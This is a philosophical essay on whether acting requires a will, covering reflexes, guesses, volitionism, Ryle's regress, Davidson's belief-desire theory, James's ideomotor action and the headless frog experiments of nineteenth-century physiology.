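# Does an agent need a will? Reflexes, guesses and action without volition

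## What is meant by acting, willing, reflex and guessing

The philosophy of action studies the difference between what someone does and what merely happens to them. Many early modern philosophers, including Descartes, Hobbes and Hume, explained this difference by the will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* summarizes their view as the claim that an action is an event caused by a desire, a volition or an act of will. Two kinds of cases challenge this view. People do many things without noticing any act of will, and some creatures and devices respond to their surroundings although they may have no will at all.

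Three examples raise the question of what counts as something a person does. A doctor taps a patient below the kneecap with a rubber hammer, and the lower leg kicks. A driver sees a child run into the road and brakes before thinking about it. A quiz contestant hears half a question and blurts out "Lisbon", which turns out to be right.

It is natural to say that the driver braked and the contestant answered, but that the patient did not do anything. None of the three felt themselves decide, and all three were responding to something outside them, so neither feature can distinguish the knee jerk from the other two cases.

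### Agents and what they do

In the broadest sense of the word, agents are everywhere: a fire acts on the log it burns. Ants that build a nest and a cat that stalks a bird act in some further sense that does not fit the fire, and philosophers argue about this narrower one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act. Agency is that capacity, or its exercise. The definition is nearly empty, and usefully so, because it separates things that act from things to which events merely happen and leaves open what more acting takes. (Computer scientists are freer with the term, and the standard textbook that Wong quotes in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) applies it to systems that receive percepts and perform actions.)

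The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines an action as purposive behaviour that aims at some change in the world or in oneself. Raising an arm to reach a book is an action, but an arm going up because another person lifts the wrist or a muscle spasms is not.

Serving a purpose is not enough to make something an action, since blinking and digestion serve purposes too. In *When Is an Action Voluntary?*, Pamela Hieronymi therefore borrows Harry Frankfurt's formula that an action is purposive movement that an agent guides. She thinks we can use the formula without a finished theory of agents, by starting from the plain difference between digesting and cooking and working towards the cases in between. She suggests that the difference may lie in flexibility, since a cook who has run out of butter can change the recipe.

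Many cases fall between the clear ones. J. L. Austin, in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956–57), asked whether sneezing, breathing, seeing and checkmating are actions. He complained that philosophers model every action on a few easy ones, such as posting letters and moving fingers.

An intentional action is something a person does on purpose, usually for a reason they could give. The same event can be intentional under one description and not under another. For example, a woman turns on the light and so alerts a burglar she knows nothing about. She turned on the light intentionally but alerted him unintentionally. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard conception of action, an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. The standard causal theory adds that the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions must have caused it. A man who jumps back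 from a car and knocks into the person behind him has therefore acted, because he meant to jump. If he had fallen into her during a dizzy spell, he would not have acted. So showing that someone did not mean to do a particular thing is not enough to show that they did not act.

### Reflexes, reactions and guesses

A reflex is a response that a stimulus triggers through a fixed pathway, without deliberation or choice. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the stimulus in a reflex is both necessary and sufficient for the response. The knee jerk is an example, because it happens only when the knee is tapped, and then it happens whatever the patient wants. The patient can also kick the same leg because they want to, and Wong uses the two kicks to illustrate the contrast between doing something and undergoing it.

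The driver's braking is harder to class as a reflex. The sight of the child set it off, but the same sight would not have sent her foot towards a pedal had she been standing at a bus stop. According to the same encyclopedia, many stimulus-driven actions occur only when the person is already in a particular intentional state. In her case, she meant to drive somewhere and presumably did not want to hit anyone. McGinn, in *Action, Reaction, and Reflex*, proposes a separate category midway between intentional action and mere reflex. In what he calls a reaction, an outside event makes the person angry, fearful or amused, and this inner state leads to the behaviour. An explanation of the braking would then have to mention the child as well as anything the driver believed or wanted. It is doubtful that braking needs its own category, since one could just as well call it an action with a very short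 history, but on either description it is more than a reflex.

A guess is an answer that someone gives, or silently settles on, while uncertain or believing they do not know. Whether an answer is a guess does not depend on how quickly it comes. A contestant who wavers for a minute between Lisbon and Madrid before picking one is still guessing, whereas an immediate "Lisbon" given with full confidence is not a guess.

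The contestant said the name after it came to mind. Saying it looks like an ordinary action, but it is harder to classify how the name came to mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on agency, Alfred Mele holds that remembering something is never an intentional action, because nobody intends beforehand to remember that very thing. A person can, however, intentionally try to get themselves to remember. The same seems true of the contestant, who meant to answer but could hardly have meant to answer "Lisbon" before the name came to mind.

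### Voluntary, intentional, conscious, deliberate

This report distinguishes between acting, willing, reflex and guessing because a case that lacks one of the four may well have the others. In everyday speech, people use the four words interchangeably, which is harmless for most purposes.

"Voluntary" is the most troublesome of these terms, and Hieronymi finds four senses in it. A blink is involuntary because the person does not guide it. Someone who sends their supervisor an email meant for their mother does act, but they do not send it to the supervisor voluntarily, because they did not mean to. In an example from Aristotle, sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm do exactly what they mean to do, yet they still seem to do it against their will. The inhabitants of Huxley's *Brave New World* carry out their plans gladly, but only because others have manipulated them into wanting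 what they want. Hieronymi recommends that scientists of action study what separates a blink from an action and what it takes to carry out a plan successfully. She regards the storm and the manipulation as problems with people's circumstances that leave their capacity to act unchanged.

The sailors' case also separates intentional from voluntary action. The philosopher John Hyman bases a definition of voluntariness on such cases. According to the review journal Jotwell, he considers voluntariness an ethical notion, not a psychological one, and holds that an act is voluntary if and only if the person does not do it out of ignorance or compulsion. Aristotle takes a similar view in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he counts what takes place under compulsion or owing to ignorance as involuntary. On Hyman's definition, a person who yields to a sufficiently grave threat acts knowingly and intentionally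 but not voluntarily. Carbonell sets out this consequence in *Intentional is not voluntary* and tries to extend it to certain kinds of ignorance. For Hieronymi, the same person acts voluntarily in one sense and involuntarily in another, so part of the disagreement may be about what "voluntary" means.

Deliberate choice is narrower than voluntary action. Aristotle says that children and animals act voluntarily but do not make deliberate choices, and that what adults do on the spur of the moment is also voluntary but not deliberately chosen. The driver's braking would be an example.

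People are sometimes conscious of things they don't guide, such as their digestion or a song going round in their head. But someone who reaches for a doorknob on purpose is usually unaware of how their fingers move to grasp it. In *What is a Will?*, Hieronymi goes further and thinks people can act intentionally without awareness. On her view, every action requires the agent to have in mind what they mean to bring about, but having something in mind is usually, not always, conscious.

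Austin also warns that "voluntarily" and "involuntarily" are not opposites. People join the army voluntarily, as opposed to something like "under constraint", and hiccup involuntarily, as opposed to something like "on purpose". Neither word fits a man who sits down in his chair in the usual way. So an argument that moves from "it was not involuntary" to "it was voluntary", and from there to "the person willed it", is weak at both steps. Austin's later paper *Three ways of spilling ink* (1966) distinguishes "intentionally", "deliberately" and "on purpose".

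### Three claims about the will

A volition, or act of will, is the mental event of willing a particular movement or deed. Those who believe in volitions think they cause the action or are its central part. A volition differs from a plan for later. Someone can intend in March to see the dentist in June, but the volition to walk there, if volitions exist, can only occur in June.

The will is the capacity for such willing, and philosophers disagree about what that capacity is. Hieronymi contrasts two views. The one she thinks more popular is that having a will means being able to step back from every influence, including one's own inclinations, and determine for oneself what to do. She prefers the view that the will is just a person's cares, beliefs, desires, commitments and fears working together to move the person, and that it can be as open to influence as they are.

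Much of the dispute about will and agency comes down to three claims.

- The strong volition claim: every action contains an act of will, or has one as its cause.
- The weak volition claim: only a being with the capacity to will can act, though it need not will each of its actions.
- The reflex claim: a system can be an agent even if its present stimulus fixes its every response.

Modern volitionists such as Carl Ginet and Hugh McCann accept the strong claim. Hieronymi mentions the common belief that only humans, or persons, or morally responsible creatures have wills. If this belief and the weak claim are both true, chickens never do anything, even though they have desires and behave accordingly.

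The strong claim, that every action involves an act of will by the agent, entails the weak claim, that whatever acts is able to will, because anything that has willed something is able to will. The weak claim does not entail the strong one. Suppose a woman scratches her ear during a conversation, and that this is an action of hers but involves no act of will. The strong claim would then be false, but the weak claim could still be true, because she is able to will and does so on other occasions. Refuting the weak claim requires an example of something that acts but cannot will at all, which would also refute the strong claim.

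A defender of the strong claim can always answer that the woman did will the scratch but did not notice. This reply is stronger than it sounds. Hieronymi argues that people have in mind what they mean to bring about, and that there is no reason to expect them to be conscious of the willing as well. So a report of having felt no act of will is evidence against the strong claim only to the extent that people normally feel their acts of will.

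The reflex claim is about what is possible, so one example would prove it, while an opponent has to rule out every example. It is also about whole systems, so it does not imply that a knee jerk is something the patient does. A patient has much more than reflexes, and the kick could fail to be her action even if a simpler creature that had only reflexes did act.

Together, the weak volition claim and the reflex claim imply that a purely reflexive system could have a will. They contradict each other only if such a system cannot have one. If willing means stepping back from all influences, it cannot, because the stimulus determines everything it does. If the will is just a set of ordinary cares and beliefs at work, the answer is less obvious. Someone might look for rudimentary cares in the wiring of a very simple animal, but states that never make the animal respond differently to the same stimulus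 would be cares and beliefs in a thin sense at best.

Both claims could also be false. Perhaps agency requires something that a purely reflexive system lacks, such as the ability to learn or to compare possible outcomes, and perhaps a creature can have that ability without a will. Refuting the reflex claim therefore does not show that agency requires a will. The dispute over free will and determinism can be set aside here, since people on either side of it can argue for or against each of the three claims.

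### Action, agent, responsibility

People often confuse three questions: whether an event was an action, whether the thing it came from is an agent, and whether that agent is responsible for it. An answer to one can look like an answer to the others.

Wong separates the problem of action, which concerns whether a given stretch of behaviour is an action, from the problem of agenthood, which concerns whether the system can act at all. If a thing cannot act, none of its behaviour is action. If it can, some of its behaviour may still not be action. A patient whose knee jerks when the doctor taps it is an agent, for example, but the jerk is not something she does. Wong observes that philosophers have mostly skipped the problem of agenthood because they took their examples from healthy adult humans, whose status as agents nobody doubted. The status of infants, insects and machines is in doubt,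 so the question of agenthood has to come first for them, although nobody can answer it without some idea of which parts of their usual behaviour would be actions.

Being responsible for something is different from doing it, or from doing it on purpose. Hieronymi points out that people can be responsible for their allergies, which are not actions, because others may reasonably expect them to manage the condition. A person under the influence of a powerful drug may do something on purpose without being responsible for it. Readers of Aristotle disagree about whether children and animals can be responsible. Paul Carron argues that Aristotle allows them a limited responsibility, so that they can be appropriately praised or blamed for what they cause through their own conscious activity.

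Austin distinguishes justifications from excuses. Suppose someone drops the tea-tray. If she says "An emotional storm was about to break out", she is justifying what she did, because she accepts responsibility but denies that dropping the tray was bad. If she says "There was a wasp", she is making an excuse. She concedes that it was bad but declines some or all of the responsibility. Her excuse doesn't settle whether she let go of the tray in a fright or her hands simply jerked. She would be denying that she did anything only if she meant that her hands jerked.

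## Raising an arm and getting out of bed

When a student raises her arm in class, her arm goes up, but it would also go up if her neighbour lifted it. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains of a person's raising an arm once we take away the arm's going up. Anyone who accepts the strong volition claim can answer that it is an act of will.

### The act of will as the answer

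The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid held a view of this kind. In his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), he described volition as the mind's determination to do, or not to do, something it believes is in its power. He admitted that this was hardly a definition, since "determination" is just another word for volition, but he thought people could form a clear idea of willing by attending to it in themselves. He also thought people can will only what they believe they can do, so a man may want to visit the moon but cannot will to go there.

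H. A. Prichard, an Oxford philosopher of the early twentieth century, went further and identified acting with willing. *Acting, Willing, Desiring* starts from the natural idea that to do something is to cause a change, either directly, as people seem to do when they turn their heads, or indirectly, as when they cure a toothache by swallowing aspirin. Prichard objects that causing a change is not itself an activity. He thinks some activity must be at work when one body makes another move, but nobody knows what it is. A man who moves his hand, however, is dimly aware of a mental activity of his own and can become more clearly aware of it by reflecting. Prichard calls this activity "willing". He thinks nobody can define it, though he distinguishes it from things such as desiring, resolving and paying attention. On his view, when people talk about moving a finger or giving a friend a headache,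 they are talking about acts of willing, which they identify by their effects.

The student has therefore done everything she has to do before her arm moves. If her arm were paralysed or numb with cold, she could perform the same activity without result. Prichard accepts that this would be the same sort of thing as an ordinary action, even though most people would not call it one. He also sees no reason why people should be able to will only movements of their own bodies. They can will a table to slide towards them, and he thinks that football spectators sometimes will a player to run faster. This makes acting very easy, because the spectator performs the same kind of activity as the player and differs only in the results.

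### An arm that someone holds down

Prichard relies on what people notice in themselves. Some nineteenth-century patients provide better evidence that a person can do their part while the body does nothing. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James quotes the physician Landry on a man who could not feel where his limbs were. When the man closed his eyes and Landry asked him to move a limb, he did, but could not tell whether the movement was large or small, or whether it had happened at all. If Landry stopped the movement, the man did not notice and thought the limb was where he had meant to put it.

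Philosophers tend to tell a more dramatic version, such as the one in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Metaphysics of Action*. The doctor blindfolds the patient and asks him to raise his arm at a signal, but secretly holds the arm down. When the blindfold comes off, the patient is surprised that he has not raised it. James also quotes Adolf Strümpell's report of a boy who had feeling only in his right eye and left ear. While someone held his fingers still, the boy thought he was opening and shutting his hand.

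Landry's patient did not raise his arm, but he still seems to have done something. He heard the signal and did what he could to obey it, which we would naturally call trying. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the case seems to have helped persuade Brian O'Shaughnessy (1973) and Jennifer Hornsby (1980) that a theory of action has to allow for tryings.

They then extend the argument to people with healthy arms. What happened in the patient at the signal need not have differed from what happens in someone whose arm is free. If he tried, then anyone who raises an arm also tries, even though they succeed. People rarely say that a student "tried" to raise her arm when it went straight up, but that may be only because the remark would suggest some difficulty. An onlooker who wrongly believed that her arm was paralysed could predict that she would try to raise it, and would not have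 to retract the prediction when the arm rose.

Trying to raise an arm usually doesn't involve doing something else first, so the trying looks like an inner event. Cleveland, in *Act Descriptions, Basic Actions, Trying*, reports that O'Shaughnessy and Hornsby both think the most basic way to describe an action is as a trying, because that description reveals an event much like the old act of will. Hugh McCann similarly argued in *Trying, Paralysis, and Volition* (1975) that a paralysed person who tries to move is willing the movement. The purpose of saying "trying" instead of "volition" is to replace a theorist's term with what Hornsby, in a remark quoted in *Trying and Mental Causation*, calls an ordinary enough word.

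In ordinary use, however, "trying" does not always refer to anything inner. *Are you trying?* questions whether the mere possibility of total failure gives us a reason to find trying in every action. It discusses Arthur Danto's example of someone who dials Jones's number, gets no answer, and says he will try again, meaning that he will dial again. If he then reaches Jones, he has succeeded without doing anything different. His trying consisted of dialling, which anyone in the room could have watched.

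Someone might say the same about the arm. If a doctor has to hold it down, the patient's muscles are presumably pulling against the doctor's hand, and this pulling could be the trying. *Acting, Willing and Trying* (1986), a dissertation against O'Shaughnessy and Hornsby, identifies both actions and physical tryings with bodily movements and posits no volitions. Complete paralysis is harder to explain this way, because no muscle pulls. But a sceptic can still say that the paralysed person intended to move and that something happened in their brain that would normally have led to movement, without agreeing that this event was an action.

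The patient's belief that he moved does not show that he was aware of willing. Strümpell asked the boy to close his eyes and keep his arm raised. After a minute or two the arm began to sink, and the boy still said he could keep it up. He may have gone on willing all that time, or he may simply have believed that his arm was where he had last put it, since he had no way of finding out that it had moved. The cases show that a person can be set on moving, and believe they have moved, when they have not. They leave open whether an act of will also occurs.

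### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle made the best-known attack on volitions in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He pointed out that people never report how many acts of will they performed before lunch, or whether these were easy or difficult. He then argued that the theory leads to an infinite regress.

1. Suppose that what makes a movement voluntary, for example pulling a trigger, is that a volition causes it.
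2. Volitions are also things that people do, so the volition must itself be either voluntary or not.
3. If the person could not help willing to pull the trigger, it is absurd to say that they pulled it voluntarily.
4. If the volition was voluntary, then by step 1 an earlier volition caused it.
5. The earlier volition was also either voluntary or not, and the same question comes up again without end.

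Nobody performs infinitely many volitions before pulling a trigger, so the theory must contain a mistake.

Prichard had seen a related problem. If acting is willing, then to will an action is to will an act of willing, and if what that second act wills is also an action, it must be a further act of willing. He concluded that people never will their actions. The student wills a change, the rising of her arm. This solves a problem about the object of willing, but Ryle was asking what makes the willing itself voluntary.

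Defenders of volitions usually reply that a volition can make a movement voluntary without itself needing another volition. McCann, for example, argues that volitions are actions by their very nature. An arm can go up without anyone raising it, so something has to explain why a particular rising is a case of raising. But a volition cannot occur without someone's willing something, so it needs no such explanation. It may also be wrong to insist that every volition is either voluntary or something the person could not help. Austin observed that neither "voluntarily" nor "involuntarily" fits some ordinary actions, such as sitting down in a chair.

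The reply stops the regress and preserves the wording of the strong volition claim, since a volition trivially contains an act of will, namely itself. But it removes much of the reason for believing in volitions. Anyone who gives this reply accepts that a person can perform an act of will without first willing it, and so has to explain why a person could not also raise an arm without first willing it.

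McCann's explanation depends on the idea that willing never just happens to people. But McGinn, who holds in *Action Explanation* that people act because they will to, says that the will "seems like a sudden upsurge from the deep". If he imagines jumping off a high building, he may feel an urge to jump even though nothing in him favors it. Such an upsurge sounds more like something that happens to a person than something they do.

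In *Mental actions*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that decisions are passive too. Carruthers describes an experiment in which people watch moving dots and press one key if most are moving right and another if most are moving left. Neural activity builds up for each option, and the decision occurs when the activity for one of them reaches a threshold. Carruthers thinks that crossing the threshold is not an action, because it takes no appreciable time and the person does not control it. A choice between two keys may be a poor model of a decision to change jobs, and not everyone would identify a decision with a volition. But if the last mental event before a movement can be passive, calling that event an act of will does not explain what makes the movement the person's own doing.

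### Beliefs and desires instead of volitions

Donald Davidson avoided the regress by explaining actions through states that are not themselves actions. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), he argued that a person's reason for doing something consists of a desire, or some other favourable attitude, and a belief about how to satisfy it, and that the reason explains the action by causing it. The student wants to ask a question and believes that raising her arm will get the teacher's attention. Her desire and belief are not actions, so there is no need to ask whether she performed them voluntarily.

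Davidson can also answer Wittgenstein without adding an inner act. He thought that raising an arm and the arm's going up could be the same event. The case where the student raises her arm differs from the one where her neighbour lifts it for her in how the event came about.

His example of the spilled coffee, from *Agency* (1971), shows what the theory counts as an action. If a man tips over his cup because he wants to make a mess, he spills his coffee intentionally. If he tips it over thinking it contains tea, he spills the coffee unintentionally, but he has still acted, because he meant to spill what was in the cup. If someone jogs his hand, the coffee still spills, but he has not acted, because he did not intend the spill under any description. None of these verdicts depends on whether the man noticed an act of will.

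But beliefs and desires can cause a movement in the wrong way. Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hand goes slack. His desire and belief cause the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he does not let go intentionally, and perhaps he does not do anything. Davidson concluded that the mental states must cause the action in the right way, and doubted that anyone could say exactly what the right way was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such deviant causal chains the most serious problem for the theory.

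McGinn cites these cases in support of the will. He argues that beliefs and desires are not enough for action, because a desire has no effect until the will consents to it. On this view, the climber lacks a volition. But a volition could also cause a movement in the wrong way. Suppose the climber does will his hand to open, but the cold has made it too stiff to move, and the strain of willing makes him tremble so hard that the rope shakes loose. His volition has then caused the movement he willed, but it is as doubtful as before that he opened his hand. Both theories need to explain what it is for a movement to be caused in the right way.

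One such account requires the mental states to guide the movement as well as start it. O'Brien (2019) notes in *Intentional agency* that defenders of causal theories often add this requirement. It plausibly implies that the climber did not let go on purpose. A man who was letting go on purpose would loosen his fingers further if the rope caught on his glove, but nothing guides the unnerved climber's hand in that way. The requirement also brings Davidson's theory closer to Frankfurt's view that action is movement the agent guides. Much of what makes a movement an action is then the guidance, and it is less clear that the guidance has to come from a belief and a desire.

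### Finding that one has got up

James thought that people could learn most of what they need to know about the will by thinking about how they get out of bed on a cold morning. In his example, a man lies in a warm bed in a room without a fire. He tells himself that he must get up, that he will be late and that it is disgraceful to stay there, and he may go on like this for an hour. Generalizing from his own case, James says that people mostly get up without any struggle or decision. The man begins to daydream about the day ahead and forgets both the warmth and the cold. It occurs to him that he must not lie there any longer, and he finds that he has got up.

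This is an example of ideomotor action, a movement that follows from the thought of it with no felt decision in between. James also describes seeing dust on his sleeve and brushing it off in the middle of a conversation, and continuing to eat nuts and raisins after dinner while he talks. He considered such movements the normal case, whereas the physiologist William Carpenter, whom he credits with the term, had treated them as curiosities.

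James holds that every idea of a movement tends to cause that movement, and does so unless a conflicting idea blocks it. He suggests an experiment in which someone imagines crooking a finger while keeping it straight. The finger tingles but stays still, because the person is also thinking of its not moving. As soon as they drop that thought, the finger bends without effort. An express decision, which James calls a fiat, is needed only to overcome a blocking idea. In the bedroom, thoughts of warmth and cold blocked the idea of getting up, so once they lapsed, no fiat was needed.

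James thought the man got up voluntarily but without a separate act of willing. He regarded such ideomotor action as the basic form of voluntary action. If he was right, the strong volition claim, as Reid and Prichard understood it, is false. The example is also evidence against Wittgenstein's suggestion that the mark of voluntary movement might be the absence of surprise, because the man is at least mildly surprised to find himself standing even though he got up voluntarily.

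Prichard discusses the same morning but explains the surprise differently. Someone who hesitates to get up needs a stronger desire to do so or a weaker aversion, and he can work on this by thinking of his breakfast going cold. When the desire is strong enough, he wills the movements. He is surprised because he was too absorbed in working on his desire to notice that it had grown. In James's version, the man has stopped working on himself and his mind has wandered.

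James's evidence is thin, since it comes from one man's memory of getting up. But Prichard also relies on introspection when he says that people are dimly aware of willing, so he cannot object that James's evidence is introspective. Prichard's account of the surprise explains how a man could overlook the growth of a desire, but not how he could overlook the willing, which Prichard says people are at least dimly aware of whenever they act.

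Prichard's theory also makes it hard to see how anyone could will something for the first time. He holds that people will a movement only if they want to will it, and that they want this only if they have some idea of what willing it might cause. A child who has never willed anything cannot have such an idea. Prichard writes that he cannot see an answer to this objection, although he thinks there must be one.

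James answers the problem for his own theory by saying that children make their first movements by reflex, by instinct or at random. These movements leave memories, and only then can a child want to make one of them again. He describes a small child at a railway station who turned pale, burst into tears and ran to James when an express train thundered past, and who was probably almost as astonished by his own behaviour as by the train. This answer does not help Prichard, because a child can learn from a reflex what a movement does, but not what willing it does. The problem arises only if willing is separate from the idea of the movement.

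### Actions without a reason

The man who finds himself out of bed poses little problem for Davidson, because the man did want to get up and thought it was time. Other examples are more troublesome for Davidson, because the person seems to act without any suitable combination of belief and desire.

O'Shaughnessy drew attention to idle movements of the tongue. While reading, a man may notice that his tongue has been moving around in his mouth. He had no purpose in moving it, and he did not know he was doing so until he noticed. There seems to be no description under which he meant to do it, so on the standard conception it was not an action. O'Shaughnessy thought it was, and called such movements sub-intentional acts. He thought they involved the will but not intention, so he took them as evidence against Davidson but not against volition.

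Rosalind Hursthouse's examples in *Arational Actions* (1991) involve strong emotion. In one, a woman who hates her rival scratches out the eyes in the rival's photograph. She knows what she is doing and does it on purpose, but she does not believe it will hurt the rival or achieve anything else. O'Brien describes her as acting purposefully without having a purpose in mind, and says the same of someone who whistles while working.

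A follower of Davidson can reply that the woman wanted to scratch out the eyes and believed that she was doing so. This fits the theory but makes its explanation nearly empty. The student's belief and desire showed what she was aiming at in raising her arm, whereas citing the woman's merely repeats that she did what she wanted. To explain why she did it, we have to mention her hatred, which led her to attack the picture without any plan for what that would accomplish.

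Carruthers (2025), in *Explaining our Actions*, argues that such exceptions are very common. His examples include habits, fast, skilled movements, and actions that come directly from emotions, and he claims that none of these result from decisions based on what the person believes and wants. His short essay *Illusions of Intentionality* (2025) describes someone who comes down to the kitchen each morning and makes coffee. They once did this because they wanted coffee and knew that they had to grind the beans first. Now the sight of the kitchen is enough to start the whole sequence. If asked, they will say that they wanted coffee, but Carruthers thinks they had no such goal, conscious or unconscious.

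His second example of habit is more convincing. Someone goes into the bathroom on a gloomy afternoon to get nail scissors, switches on the light and finds themselves brushing their teeth. Their current goal was to get the scissors, so it cannot have produced the routine. The coffee example is less clear because the routine and the goal of making coffee would lead to the same movements. The bathroom example shows that a habit can run without the goal it once served, but the person in the kitchen may still want coffee, and may stop when they remember that they gave it up yesterday.

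Carruthers's example of skilled movement is a professional tennis player returning a serve. A serve at 125 miles per hour reaches a player standing twelve feet behind the baseline in about half a second, and what strikes the retina takes almost that long to reach consciousness. A separate, faster visual system guides the player's arm. He must therefore choose between forehand and backhand, and carry out most of the stroke, before he consciously sees the ball coming. If he says afterwards that he saw it heading for his backhand and decided to play across the court, he is inventing a reason.

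This shows that the player did not consciously decide on the stroke during that half second, but it shows less about whether he acted for a reason. He wanted to return the serve and win the match, and would not have swung at the ball otherwise. Carruthers qualifies his claim by saying that the player's explanation is false if "see" and "decide" mean consciously seeing and deciding, which he thinks they almost certainly do. Davidson's theory does not require beliefs and desires to be conscious at the moment of acting. The better objection to it is that a trained system produced the choice between forehand and backhand, and that this system, according to Carruthers, works independently of decision-making.

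His last example is a hiker who turns and runs when a bear appears from behind a bush. She may say later that she wanted to get to safety. According to Carruthers, she unconsciously registered the danger, which produced bodily signs of fear and an urge to retreat. Such urges lead to movement unless inhibited, and a strong one can make a person move before she can stop it. This is plausible for the hiker's first steps. If she keeps running for a minute, steers around trees and heads for her car, it is much harder to believe that the goal of getting to safety plays no part.

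In *Which actions?*, Carruthers defends calling all these things actions even though no decision lies behind them. He argues that people do many things spontaneously and without reflection that are unquestionably their own doing, and that skilled and emotional actions involve the self no less than these. He is replying to philosophers who say that people are passive in their habits and emotional outbursts. He allows that someone who thinks for a long time before acting brings more of their beliefs and values to bear, and that others may hold them especially responsible for what they then do. This is a sensible account of degrees of involvement, but it leaves open where action stops and mere movement begins. Someone who brushes their teeth at the wrong time of day has made a mistake, but they still hold the brush properly and move it over their teeth, whereas the climber's slackening hand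 has no such organization.

### Willing that nobody notices

These examples don't refute volitionism, because the volitionist can say, as with the woman who scratched her ear, that the man getting out of bed and the tennis player did will their movements, but too briefly to notice. McGinn takes this view of humming, pursing one's lips, pulling an ear lobe and even sleepwalking, which he says are all "actively willed", although the usual beliefs and desires are missing.

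This reply needs some way of telling when a volition has occurred, other than the fact that the person acted. Otherwise the claim that every action involves a volition would be true whatever people did, and it could not explain why humming is an action and digestion is not. McGinn offers none. He calls the will a mystery and says nobody can explain what willing is.

Introspection would be one way. Prichard thinks that people can become aware of their willing by reflecting on it, and Jennifer Hornsby, in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (1998), gives an example that makes this attractive. If someone wired up your nerves so that another person could make your finger move, you would not be moving your finger, and you would also miss the characteristic experience of doing so. Hornsby suggests that volition could be this conscious side of acting, and so a part of everyone's experience,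 even if not every action has a volition as a part or cause. People can check this proposal, but it does not support the strong volition claim. The reader did not experience the movements of his tongue as his own doing until he noticed them, and a sleepwalker may never notice his movements.

A volitionist could instead look for the act of will in the brain. Experimenters have tried to time the moment when people feel themselves decide, but an unnoticed volition would need some other sign, such as the signal the brain sends to the muscles, which scientists can record. However, if a volition is just this signal, the man who brushed his teeth by mistake had as many volitions as the man who meant to, and insects may have them too. It is also doubtful that the person sends the signal. McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, divides the raising of an arm between two agents, the person who tries to raise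 it and the brain that activates the right muscles.

A simpler test is to ask the person to stop. Someone who learns that they are humming or moving their tongue can usually stop at once, whereas nobody can stop digesting. The test distinguishes these cases correctly, and anyone can carry it out. But it tests whether the person can control the movement, and gives no reason to think that an event of willing started it. It therefore fits the weak volition claim, that only a being with the capacity to will can act, better than the strong one. A volitionist who wants the strong claim to be more than a definition still has to say what an unnoticed volition would change.

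### Making it happen

John Hyman, who defines voluntariness in terms of ignorance and compulsion, thinks the search for a mental ingredient in action was a mistake from the beginning. In *Three Fallacies about Action*, he defines action as causing change. An agent is whatever causes the change, and a patient is whatever undergoes it. When Paul melts butter in a pan, he is the agent and the butter is the patient. The sun can also melt butter, and "melt" means the same in both cases. Likewise, "build" means the same whether Paul builds a shed or wasps build a nest. Some verbs, such as "murder", do imply something about the agent's mind, which is why a shark can kill but not murder. Hyman sees no reason to think that all verbs of action do.

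He argues that philosophers confused the distinction between active and passive with the distinction between voluntary and not voluntary. Someone who treads on an ant without noticing kills it, but not voluntarily. People can also be voluntarily passive, as when a child lets someone carry her to bed or a patient chooses to have an operation. If some actions are not voluntary and some voluntary things are not actions, then an act of will cannot be what makes something an action.

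Hyman traces the confusion partly to John Locke, who believed that a billiard ball only passes on the motion it has received. Locke thought the ball does not really produce motion, because it loses as much as it gives. He thought people get their idea of producing motion from moving their own bodies by willing. Hyman replies that human bodies obey the same conservation laws as billiard balls, so if producing motion meant adding to the total, people could not do it either, except by a miracle.

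He also objects to Prichard's view that the student's action is a mental event that makes her arm rise. Other people in the class can see her raise her arm, but they cannot see events inside her head or nervous system. Hyman does not identify her action with the rising of the arm either, because causing something is different from the thing caused, as murdering Caesar is different from Caesar's death. Her action is her causing of the movement, so it is not one of the events in the chain from her brain to her arm. He therefore answers Wittgenstein's question by saying that if we subtract the fact that her arm went up, the fact that she made it go up is left.

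Agents do not need a will in the broad sense in which fire acts on a log and the sun acts on butter. Few volitionists meant to deny that, since they were asking what distinguishes people, and perhaps animals, from things like the sun. Hyman's human examples are more relevant, though not all of them refute the strong volition claim. The person who trod on the ant took the step voluntarily, so a volitionist can say the step involved an act of will. A better example is the sleeper who pulls up the blanket. Hyman says the sleeper does this, but not voluntarily, because they do it unconsciously. A volitionist can reject this example only by claiming that people will things in their sleep.

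Hyman's answer also leaves unclear what counts as "she". When a muscle spasm lifts the student's arm, part of her body causes the arm to rise, yet she does not raise it. O'Brien describes a similar problem for complex machines and other systems, where causes may operate inside the system without the system itself controlling the result. Hyman accepts that a heart acts when it pumps blood, so he can say that the muscle acted and the student did not. But he then needs to explain when the activity of a part counts as the activity of the whole, and it is not enough that something in her caused the movement.

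## The headless frog that wipes acid from its skin

A spasm can lift a student's arm without her lifting it, even though the muscle is part of her. Nineteenth-century physiologists found a harder case when they destroyed animals' brains and saw the bodies go on doing things that looked deliberate. They experimented on fish, birds and dogs, but most often on frogs, and argued for decades about whether what remained of a frog could want anything.

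### Changing feet

The dispute began with a book that the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published in 1853. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) describes his most famous experiment as later textbooks taught it. The experimenter destroys a frog's brain with a needle but leaves the spinal cord intact (Pflüger himself apparently cut off the whole head). He hangs the frog from a hook and touches its thigh with filter paper soaked in acetic acid. The frog wipes the acid off with one of its feet. The experimenter rinses the frog, waits five minutes, amputates that foot and applies the acid again. Usually the frog then wipes with a different foot or rubs its thigh against something within reach.

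The wiping is also accurate. Paton, in *Experiments in Reference to Section II. of a Paper* (1858), removed a frog's entire brain and touched its skin with a needle point. When he touched the lower back on the right, the frog raised its right hind foot and passed its toes over the spot. When he touched the left side, it used its left foot, and when he touched the right shoulder, it brought its right hind leg up to the shoulder.

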